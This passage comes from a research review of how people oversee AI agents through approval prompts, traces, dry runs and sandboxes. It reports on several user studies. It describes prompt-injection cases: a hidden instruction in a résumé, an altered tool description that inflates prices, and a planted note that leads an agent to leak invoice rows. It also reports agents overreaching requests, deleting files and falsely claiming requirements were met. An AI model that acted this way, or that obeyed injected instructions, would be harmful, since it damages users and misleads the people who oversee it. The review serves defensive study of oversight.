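About 35% of players caught every threat. They didn't need to be experts to do this, because an average play contained only three or four threats. Someone with a two-in-three chance of catching each threat would catch three out of three about 30% of the time. Some players caught every threat by denying nearly every command. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while denying at most a fifth of the harmless commands. Another 7% approved every command they saw.

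### Harmless commands that players refused

The game's author also lists three harmless commands that players often denied:

- `npm config set registry https://npm.internal` tells npm to download packages from a company's internal server. Players denied it 59% of the time.
- `rm -rf dist/` deletes a folder of finished program files, which the next build normally creates again. Players denied it 45% of the time.
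- `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)` stops whatever program is using network port 3000, often a test server that has crashed. Players denied it 43% of the time.

Users denied `npm run analyze`, an attack that would have sent data to a stranger, only 35.3% of the time, less often than they stopped an agent from deleting old build files. Many seem to have judged commands by how alarming they looked, and `npm run` looks routine compared with `rm -rf` or `kill`.

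The author picked these three rates as examples of excessive caution, so they are not typical. Denying the first command is also defensible, because the same command with an attacker's address would make npm install the attacker's packages, and a player can't know which servers belong to an imaginary company. An employee would probably recognize the address at once.

### Why the players caught more than the testers

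Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the players stopped about two thirds. The timer can't explain the gap, because it gave players less time to think. They had other advantages:

Players knew that dangerous commands would appear, and their goal was to find them. The testers were doing coding work and didn't know that anyone was interested in their approvals.

About 34% of the game's commands were threats, so denying a command was routine. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones. People who expect danger deny more commands of every kind, which fits the high denial rates for `rm -rf dist/` and the other harmless commands.

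The players were unpaid, and many came from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. People who play a game about shell security for fun probably know more about the subject than most. The figures also count plays rather than players, so anyone who played several times could learn some of the game's 37 threats.

The game was also too short to show how an afternoon of approving commands affects people. Misses fell over the first few commands and rose again toward the end of each game. The rise may reflect fatigue, although the author notes that players may have hurried as time ran out.

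Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. The comparison still helps with the question that Anthropic's design left open, because players caught about 88% of openly destructive commands within seconds. If the testers knew as much about the shell as the players did, most of them could have recognized such a command, and their main problem was that they weren't looking for one. However, the testers' experience is unknown. Inattention also isn't the only problem, since players told to look for threats still approved `npm run analyze` two times out of three.

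Anthropic designed Claude Code's prompts for developers, assuming that they can read shell commands and would very likely judge the risk correctly. The game's results support this assumption for `rm -rf /`, but much less for the other kinds of threat. But for Cowork, its agent for office work, Anthropic wrote that non-technical workers shouldn't be expected to judge a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and the folders inside it. That seems sensible, but it is a design decision rather than a finding, and neither the study nor the game reports separate results for people without software training.

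### What a 97% approval rate can show

Outside experiments, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. In March, Anthropic's figure was 93%. It doesn't explain the increase, which could mean that users became less careful or that the agent proposed fewer bad commands.

Suppose an agent shows 1,000 prompts and 5 of the commands are dangerous. A user who approves 97% denies 30. Those 30 could include all 5 dangerous commands or none, so her catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. An approval rate is more informative when dangerous commands are common. In the game, a player who approved 97% of 100 commands, 34 of them threats, would have denied 3 and missed at least 31 threats.

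The logs don't include the number of dangerous requests, and a user may deny a harmless command because she wants the work done differently. Other evidence, including the testers' results and a survey, better supports the suspicion that people don't look closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of the 203 developers surveyed said they often approve at least one type of action without close review.

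The same users are much more critical of plans. Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users reject 39% of these descriptions. A plan is easier to argue with than `npm run build` because it is about the goal, which the user knows better than anyone, and because it arrives before the work starts, when changing direction is easy. Users can also reject a whole plan because they object to one step. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that users understand plans better, since someone can reject a plan for using the wrong programming language and overlook the step that deletes a database.

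### Users who switch the prompts off

The 97% covers only the prompts that Claude Code shows, and many users have chosen to see fewer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows certain shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, apparently as shares of all active users. An interpreter runs any program it receives, including one that deletes files as `rm` does, so users who think they have approved only one programming language have approved almost any action.

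Some of these users may be making a reasonable choice, for example because they work in a sandbox or on files they can easily replace. Others may have given up on prompts they couldn't judge, but the settings look the same in both cases.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. Watching can work well when an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but a command can delete a folder in a fraction of a second, before the user can interrupt it.

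*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information. One of those prompts showed only `python3 setup.py`, which runs a script whose contents the user couldn't see. Some users therefore lost files after answering a prompt that even a careful reader couldn't have judged. The reports can't be used to estimate how often prompts work, because people who stop a bad command in time have less reason to write one.

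### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on the two scales for severity and explicit request. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

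Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

The percentages cover only flagged sessions, though, and a user would want to know the risk across all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, 6.3% of the flagged sessions would be harmful. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the figure would be 2.4%. The two modes would be equally dangerous, and the percentages would differ only because the systems flagged more harmless auto mode sessions. This could happen if, for example, auto mode sessions were longer and gave the systems more to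 flag. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. Anthropic had recommended this in March, saying auto mode was no replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

A session in manual mode may also have included commands that nobody reviewed. If a user had already allowed all Python commands, a harmful one could run without a prompt. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside and checks the command. Part of the 6.3% could come from permissions users had granted earlier, rather than from commands they approved during the session.

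## Experiments on approving everyday actions described in plain words

People in the shell experiments may have approved dangerous commands because they couldn't understand them. An agent that books travel or sends messages can describe its next action in a sentence that takes no technical knowledge to understand, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". The user still has to judge whether she asked for the pass, whether she wants it, and whether the sentence is accurate.

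### A simulated day with 18 actions

Yan tested 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a scripted assistant that sorted an inbox in the morning, got its user to the airport in the afternoon and finished her trip plans in the evening. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 airport ride, and the other 7 were overreach. Each action was described in plain words, with the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants saw the tool's technical name only if they clicked an icon.

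Each participant used one of three permission designs:

- With approval of every action (34 people), the participant allowed or denied all 18.
- With automatic review (44 people), a language model had judged the script in advance. It let 8 actions run and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach.
- With standing rules (35 people), the participant first chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

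People who were asked to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. They distinguished the two kinds fairly well (sensitivity, d′, of about 1.8) but leaned toward approval (bias, c, of about 0.7). They spent about eight seconds on each action.

Approval rates for the overreach actions varied widely. The table's standing-rules column covers only people whose rule was "Ask me first", since the others saw no prompt.

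| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
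| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The airport call has a large effect on the average. Without it, people asked to approve each action would have blocked about 68% of the overreach. The catch rate therefore depends partly on which kinds of overreach a researcher puts in the script.

Participants approved the permanent deletion of the timesheet as often as the $12 insurance, 12 times out of 34 each. They may have given little weight to reversibility, but the timesheet belonged to an imaginary person, and they weren't told whether she might need it again.

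### Why standing rules blocked less

Participants with standing rules blocked only 97 of 245 overreach actions (39.6%). They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "Ask me first", 16 to "Never" and 10 to "Do it automatically". They were therefore asked about 199 of the overreach actions, and they approved 133 of them. Only 15 ran automatically because a rule allowed them.

The difference may be partly because the strictest people had chosen "Never", so the prompts went to more permissive people. But this can't explain all of it. Even if we count every action that a "Never" rule stopped as a denial, 60% of the overreach went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% when people decided on each action individually. Perhaps people who had just set up rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't collect their reasons.

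After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action did (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and automatic review was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Assignment wasn't fully random, because Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later than the rest. But among the 94 people from the initial, randomized recruitment, the gap between standing rules and approval of every action was similar, at 25 points.

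"Ask me first" was a sensible choice for spending, because the same rule covered the ride the user needed and the lounge pass she hadn't requested. Participants who chose "Never" blocked 11 required actions in total. For private information, "Never" would have blocked no required actions, since both actions of that kind were overreach. Participants had no way of knowing this in advance, and 23 of 35 chose to be asked.

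Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so these reports couldn't show which design blocked the least.

### Whether approving a useful extra is an error

If a user reads the prompt about the airport call, likes the idea and presses "Allow", she adds the call to the task. The agent goes beyond her request when it proposes this, but she authorizes the call before it happens.

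Yan therefore treats task authorization and personal preference as separate standards. They can also conflict in the other direction, as when the task requires the $35 ride but the user still wants the agent to ask before it spends her money.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) rejects the assumption that there is a true answer to which actions are "risky". *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for software that checks agents' actions, at least separates irrelevant actions from harmful ones, with three labels: allowed, unrelated to the user's objective, and unsafe. Even these labels don't suit the airport call very well, since it is harmless and obviously connected to the trip, but nobody asked for it.

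Participants who approved all the extras they wanted would therefore have had a catch rate below 100% without making any mistakes. Some approvals look more doubtful, though. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked participants about similar actions. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the overreach prompts matched a question the participant had answered "Never". Participants approved 24 of these prompts, and 17 of the 35 people in the group approved at least one.

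Participants may have changed their minds when they saw the specific case, but the wording had also changed. The earlier question described financial accounts "which you didn't ask it to open", while the prompt was only "Read your recent bank transactions". When participants saw the prompt, they had to notice for themselves that the action went beyond the request.

### Programmers who missed silent defects

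Programmers have similar trouble when nothing signals a problem. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks, and a coding agent wrote one function for each. In two tasks, the function broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants reviewed finished code rather than deciding whether to allow an action, and the task required Python. But they judged whether the agent had done what a written brief asked, and they could reopen the brief at any time.

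Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that people often group together as "oversight". Perceived oversight is how confident participants felt and how thoroughly they thought they had checked. Behavioral oversight is what they did to check, such as running their own examples. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high after a miss as after a fix. Ratings of thoroughness were a better indicator of whether participants had fixed a defect, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed.

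Most participants did check the code, but many of their checks couldn't have revealed the defect:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without a targeted check of this kind.

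In one task, the agent wrote a function that added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge necessarily exposed the error. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would have, because the function would return 50 instead of 0. To think of that test, a participant had to reread the brief and ask what the agent might have left out.

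Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Feedback may have helped. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Success rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% is weak evidence about agents' mistakes in general.

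A visible failure seems to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came between the failure and the defect. Those 11 cases involved just six people, so the drop needs confirmation.

### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

A user may also have to notice that a website is trying to mislead her agent. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates people's choices. One example is a setting that is switched on by default and assumes the user's consent.

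Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, doing the other eight. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. On average across the 16 designs, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when overseeing Operator.

Operator deserves part of the credit. In an earlier test without participants, it avoided 11 of the designs by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants did much worse on those five:

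| Manipulative design | Avoided alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected setting that assumes consent | 33% | 80% |
| Checkbox with confusing wording | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to communicate or disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information that looks irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of the other 11 designs | 90% | 98% |

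People working alone also had the most trouble with the five designs, so Operator's questions weren't necessarily the cause. But an agent that asks for help only with difficult decisions gives its user the decisions she is most likely to get wrong.

Tang and colleagues write that oversight improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. With 22 participants split between the two conditions, one person can change a task's rate by about nine percentage points, so the average across tasks is more informative than the result for any single task.

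Participants often avoided a manipulation without recognizing it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, they answered "no" in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked. "I did not even see other ones", one participant said. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent made its choices.

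Other research also suggests that people resist manipulation better than agents do but still often fall for it. In *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents*, manipulative designs steered leading agents toward a bad outcome in over 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* tested attacks hidden in web pages on six agents and 39 people. It found that people also fell for many of the attacks, and it warns that simple human oversight may not reliably prevent such failures.

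### When the agent itself misleads the user

All the action descriptions in Yan's experiment were accurate, but real ones may not be, especially if an attacker has tampered with what the agent reads. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people three tasks each with compromised agents. In one task, a hidden instruction in a résumé changed how the agent ranked job candidates. In another, an altered tool description made a travel agent inflate the price of a competitor's ticket.

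After the tasks, participants answered whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Counting "unsure" as noticing, the rate was 14.1% overall, but it depended on the warnings they had seen:

- 8.6% with a single notice at the start
- 20.0% with a reminder beside every response
- 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious

The paper's summary gives only the 8.6%. It also says that 2.7% correctly identified the attack, which seems to refer to the same group, the one with the weakest warning. The paper reports two different sets of group sizes, so the exact differences between warnings are uncertain.

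The alert helped most when participants could easily check the result. For a badly written cover letter, it raised the share who noticed something wrong from 6.3% to 40%. For the inflated ticket price, which a user would have to compare with another source, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Knowing that the stakes were high didn't seem to be enough for participants to notice problems. They rated the medical task as the most serious of the nine, but noticed something wrong in it only 7.3% of the time.

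Li and colleagues conclude that technical experts are often more susceptible, because they judge the quality of an agent's work and trust its process without checking it. The evidence for this is weak. With the single notice, 6.8% of technical professionals and 9.6% of other users noticed something, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of 69 and 114. A safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible advantage.

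The study also doesn't measure false alarms, because every participant worked with compromised agents. Since participants never had to allow or deny the harmful step, the results don't show how many would have approved it.

### Judging the fit as well as the wording

Yan's participants probably understood "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", although Yan didn't test comprehension. Like the players of the browser game, they had an advantage over most users, because they knew their job was to make decisions and because unwanted actions came up often.

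The language model in Yan's experiment referred all seven overreach actions to the user, along with three that the task required. It had only the user's request, the preceding scene and a description of the action. Recognizing that an action went beyond the request didn't require private knowledge of the user, at least in this short script, but deciding whether she would welcome it does. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists the user's context and preferences, and changing requirements, among the reasons to keep a person involved.

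This suggests that software could point out when an action goes beyond the user's request and let her decide whether she wants it anyway. Participants with automatic review received a weak form of that hint, because they knew the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. They still approved 46% of the overreach. Some may have liked the extras, and others may not have thought about why the assistant was asking. Yan didn't test a prompt with an explicit warning that the action went beyond the request.

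Such a sentence also wouldn't help when the request is ambiguous or when only the user knows the missing fact, such as which of her holiday videos she hasn't copied yet.

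## Tests of interfaces that show the outcome as well as the request

An approval prompt could restate the user's request and describe the next action's consequences. Hossain and colleagues compared such a prompt with three simpler ones. Other researchers have built tools that try out an action without changing the user's real files, so she can see the result before it becomes permanent.

### When every step looks allowed

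Suppose a user asks an agent to check her supplier invoices and send her auditor only the totals. An attacker has planted instructions in a note from one supplier, and they lead the agent to copy every invoice row into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then proposes sending this file to the auditor. It has permission to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's rule because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier.

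Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognize only by connecting the proposed action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending the file to someone the user has ruled out, is visible in the action itself. If the prompt shows only the last step, a careful reader can catch a local violation but not a cumulative one.

### Four prompts for the same actions

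The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompts. Each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's rules, for a total of 960 decisions.

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact values in the tool call, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log also showed the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order.
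- The combined-effect prompt contained the same facts as the full log, but it highlighted the relevant steps and stated their joint effect above the buttons. In the invoice case, it said that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It left the user to decide whether this broke her rule.

| | Conventional | Detailed | Full log | Combined effect |
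|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless actions approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |

People shown the conventional prompt denied 45.0% of the unsafe actions and 8.3% of the harmless ones, so d′ is −0.13 − (−1.38), or about 1.3. With the combined-effect prompt, they denied 75.8% of the unsafe actions and 14.2% of the harmless ones, so d′ is 0.70 − (−1.07), or about 1.8.

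People who saw more information were therefore better at telling unsafe actions from harmless ones. They were also more willing to deny actions overall, since c fell from 0.75 to 0.19. If their willingness to deny had changed but their ability to tell the actions apart had not, they would have approved about 33% of the unsafe actions and denied about 21% of the harmless ones, instead of the actual 14%.

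Most of the improvement came from adding information. Only the comparison between the full log and the combined-effect prompt tests whether organizing the same facts differently helps, and its result is uncertain. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe actions with the log and 29 of 120 with the combined-effect prompt. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe actions was 7.9 percentage points lower with the prompt, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The interval for the difference in comprehension also includes zero. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory because they hadn't registered it in advance, so another experiment would have to confirm even whether reorganizing the facts helps rather than hurts.

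The gain from showing the earlier steps may also be smaller for real users. The conventional and detailed prompts didn't show the user's restriction, but a real user would have written it herself. She may have forgotten it by the agent's twelfth step. She would also lack the file's history, as participants did in the experiment.

With the combined-effect prompt, people approved 7 of 40 local violations, although the problem was visible in the action itself. For violations that depended on several linked steps, they approved 7 of 30 with the full log and the same number with the combined-effect prompt. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too short to explain a chain of several files.

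### Where the statement of the effect comes from

To produce such a statement, a monitoring program records what the agent's tools do instead of relying on the agent's description. Each new file inherits the history of its source files. If the agent writes `report.csv` after reading `totals.csv` and `invoices.csv`, the program cautiously treats both as sources, even if the agent copied nothing from `invoices.csv`. Before the next action, the program compares its expected effect with the user's rules and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the program's record is incomplete, "unknown".

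The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the study didn't test what people do when a statement is wrong. The researchers say a future study needs to test this. In a separate test without people, the program flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It also wrongly flagged 5 of 120 harmless actions. When the researchers withheld part of the record, the share of cumulative violations it caught fell from 86% to 64%.

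One test had the program block violations and unknown cases without asking anyone. In simulated attacks, one agent carried out unauthorized actions in 52 of 120 runs without the block and in 6 with it. With the block, the agent also failed to complete 4 of the 104 harmless tasks it had completed without it. Leaving the check to software works if the user has stated a rule that software can check, such as "totals only", but it can't help with a preference she never wrote down.

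### Dry runs

A dry run reports what a command would do without carrying it out. Some programs have one built in. Terraform, for example, can list the resources it would destroy, and in Grigorev's case that list would have included the live database.

Shell users often make their own dry run by putting `echo`, which prints text, in front of a command. Three of the seven participants in the ShellVis study by Horowitz and Heer mentioned doing this or something similar. It works because the shell expands variables and wildcards before it runs `echo`. If the variable in Steam's script is empty, `echo rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` prints something like `rm -rf /bin /etc /home`, which makes the mistake obvious.

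But the method fails in ways that a beginner is unlikely to expect:

- `echo rm -r ~/Movies/Old Holidays` prints the same line whether or not the folder name has quotation marks around it, because `echo` puts a space between the words it receives. The user can't see that `rm` would look for two folders.
- `echo cat doc doc.end > doc` destroys the text in `doc`. The redirection still takes effect, so the file then contains only the words "cat doc doc.end".
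- `echo npm run build` prints `npm run build`, which the user already knew.

A user can do a dry run of a request to an online service only if the service offers one, and the service's developers decide which side effects it reports. A dry run also reflects only the state of the system when it ran. If a program later saves another file into the folder, a command that uses * to select every file there will include the new one, even though the dry run didn't list it.

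### Before-and-after comparisons

Another way to find out what an action does is to record the state of the files or database before and after running it, then list the differences. This doesn't require anyone to understand the command, so it also works for `npm run build`.

Showing the outcome would have helped with the shop's query, for which PostgreSQL reports only `DELETE 12`. The user could run the query inside a transaction and count the rows in every table before and after. She would see that the query had also deleted orders and order lines, and she could still cancel the transaction.

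However, someone has to decide what to compare. Row counts don't change if a query overwrites every customer's address. A list of changed files doesn't include an email that the agent sent, or a password file that it read and uploaded. Unless the action ran on a copy or inside a transaction, users see the comparison only after any damage is done.

A long list of differences is also hard to use. In the incident with the 614 junctions, the agent deleted about 55,550 files instead of 7,300. Few people would have read a list of that many names, but the total alone could have alerted a user who knew roughly how many files the task should affect.

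### Sandboxed trials

A sandboxed trial lets the command run but keeps its changes apart from the real files. It can do this with an overlay file system, which works as follows:

1. The command reads the user's real files.
2. When it changes or deletes a file, the overlay records the change in a separate layer and leaves the original alone.
3. Later commands in the trial see the changed version, as they would in a real run.
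4. When the trial ends, the layer contains everything that changed, and the user can discard it.

A Linux tool called `try` shows what a single command would change and can then apply the changes if the user likes them. ShellVis shows the changes for every command in a script. Horowitz and Heer describe a script meant to sort photos into folders by year. If the folder `2022` doesn't exist yet, the command meant to move a photo there renames the photo to `2022` instead, and the next photo from that year overwrites it. ShellVis shows the changed files beside the command, so the user can see the problem and correct the script while the original photos are still intact.

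All seven participants rated both the sandbox and the line-by-line feedback 5 out of 5 for usefulness. Several said they felt safer or more confident. But the study had no comparison group and didn't measure how many mistakes people caught with and without ShellVis. Everyone had used the shell for at least a year, and Horowitz and Heer warn against drawing conclusions about beginners. The participants were also writing or reading scripts for a task in front of them, while an agent's user may have to interrupt other work to look at a preview.

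Several participants pointed out that users can miss errors in loops. ShellVis shows one pass through a loop at a time, and the user moves a slider to see the others. If a script handles 299 photos correctly and overwrites one, it will look fine unless the user happens to stop at that one or checks all 300.

The prototype's protection is also incomplete, because on macOS it covers only files that the script names relative to the current folder. The shell turns `~` into a full path, so a trial of `rm -r ~/Movies/Holidays` would delete the real videos. Horowitz and Heer say that this limitation rules out use by people who may not know about it, and they expect it would be easier to fix on Linux.

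Remote services are a more basic problem, because a program on the user's computer can't predict how an arbitrary service will respond. ShellVis therefore lets network requests through. If a script books a flight, the trial run actually books it, and the real run may book it again. Horowitz and Heer suggest pausing at each such request so that the user can allow it, cancel it or type in the response she expects, but they haven't tested this. Pausing would bring back the approval prompt for the actions the sandbox can't preview.

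### Holding an agent's file changes for review

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes making such an overlay a permanent part of an agent's work. The proposal is based on 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the 207 that described damage or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved unwanted writing, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. The harm reached files outside the project folder in 42% of the cases where the location was known, and the user couldn't fully recover in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. People are probably more likely to report severe losses, so these percentages don't represent agents' mistakes in general.

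YoloFS is a Linux file system that holds every change until the user accepts or rejects it. After each command, the agent receives a summary of the files it created, changed or deleted, and it can go back to an earlier state. The user can see the same kind of list. If a build command also deletes the key she uses to log in to servers, the list shows the deletion, even though the key is outside the project folder. Because holding back changes can't undo a leak, YoloFS can also ask for permission before the agent reads a file.

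The evaluation in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* used 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. One command that was supposed to check code for errors deleted source files. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight projects. It accepted the changes in the other three because they looked like part of the task. For example, one script copied the source code to a new folder for release and then deleted the original.

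In those three projects, a user could still have rejected the changes. The cases left to the user were the ones that had already misled the agent. No users took part, because a program answered every prompt, so we don't know how many people would have noticed that the source folder was missing.

On 112 routine tasks, the agent stopped for permission 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 times without it. The user is interrupted less often but has one larger decision to make at the end. That decision can cover more than 100,000 changed files, as it did when the researchers built the Linux kernel several times to test the system's speed. Software could hide the files that every build creates, but it would have to do so without also hiding an important deletion.

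Waiting until the end also creates a problem if the user keeps working. She may edit the real document while the agent's version is waiting for approval, and accepting the agent's changes could overwrite hers. The published tests don't cover this situation.

People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a short, accurate list. Dissanayake and colleagues report that programmers sometimes misinterpreted the evidence from their own checks.

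### Clearer displays and false confidence

Many agents also keep a trace, a record of the steps they have taken. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reports three studies of how traces are displayed, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates websites.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could step in while it worked. One task asked the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

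The second study compared ways of summarizing a finished task. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several who accepted a wrong answer said the steps looked reasonable. The designs were tested on different tasks, so the size of the gap is unreliable.

For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the trace and compared this display with the original. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

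| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants recognized 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. They were faster with the new display, and more confident when they were mistaken, but both differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes it.

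Green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the new display by hand but deliberately kept the agent's errors, so it showed a requirement as met even when the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the statements came from a record independent of the agent's account, and people's confidence matched whether their answers were right somewhat better with the combined-effect prompt than with the full log (Brier scores of 0.143 and 0.164). The source of the summary could explain why the two studies had different results. But the tasks and participants also differed, and a Brier score improves when people get more answers right.

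Speed is weak evidence of good oversight, especially when people already know where to look. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about an agent's trace in 90 seconds on average with a new display, compared with 145 seconds with an existing one. The questions included the location of the relevant information, so the study didn't test whether participants would have spotted a problem on their own.

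### Checking partway through a task

In all but the first of these trace studies, participants reviewed finished work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked whether users save time if the agent stops for a check before the work is finished. They modeled the trade-off between the time each check takes and the time lost when an error is found late. When users find an error, they look back through the steps since the last check, correct the first wrong one and wait while the agent repeats the rest.

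In the study's shopping task, the agent had a simulated 87.5% chance of getting each of eight steps right, so its chance of getting all eight right was 0.875⁸, or about 34%. Each step takes 20 seconds to repeat. If the agent makes a mistake in step 2 and the user finds it after step 8, the agent has to repeat seven steps, which takes 140 seconds, compared with two steps and 40 seconds if the user checks after step 3. The model calculates the expected time for each possible schedule of checks and picks the schedule with the shortest.

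Zhou and colleagues tested these schedules with 48 people on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Participants finished in 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks and 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Participants also spent 38% less time on each check, since they had fewer steps to consider.

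The experiment measured time spent on repairable mistakes. A user can still remove a wrong item from a shopping cart at the next check, but by then an e-mail sent in error has already reached its recipient. The researchers suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is, but they didn't test them. Participants also had more reason to look closely than they would with an agent that rarely fails, because six of each person's seven trials contained an error.

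### Which judgments each design helps with

The designs give different kinds of help with the three judgments behind an approval:

| Design | What will change? | Does the task call for it? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-effect prompt | Yes, if the record is complete | Yes, it shows the user's own rule beside the effect | No |
| Dry run | Partly, it can name the targets | Only if a target looks out of place | No |
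| Before-and-after comparison | Yes, for whatever it covers | Only if a change looks out of place | No, unless the earlier state still exists |
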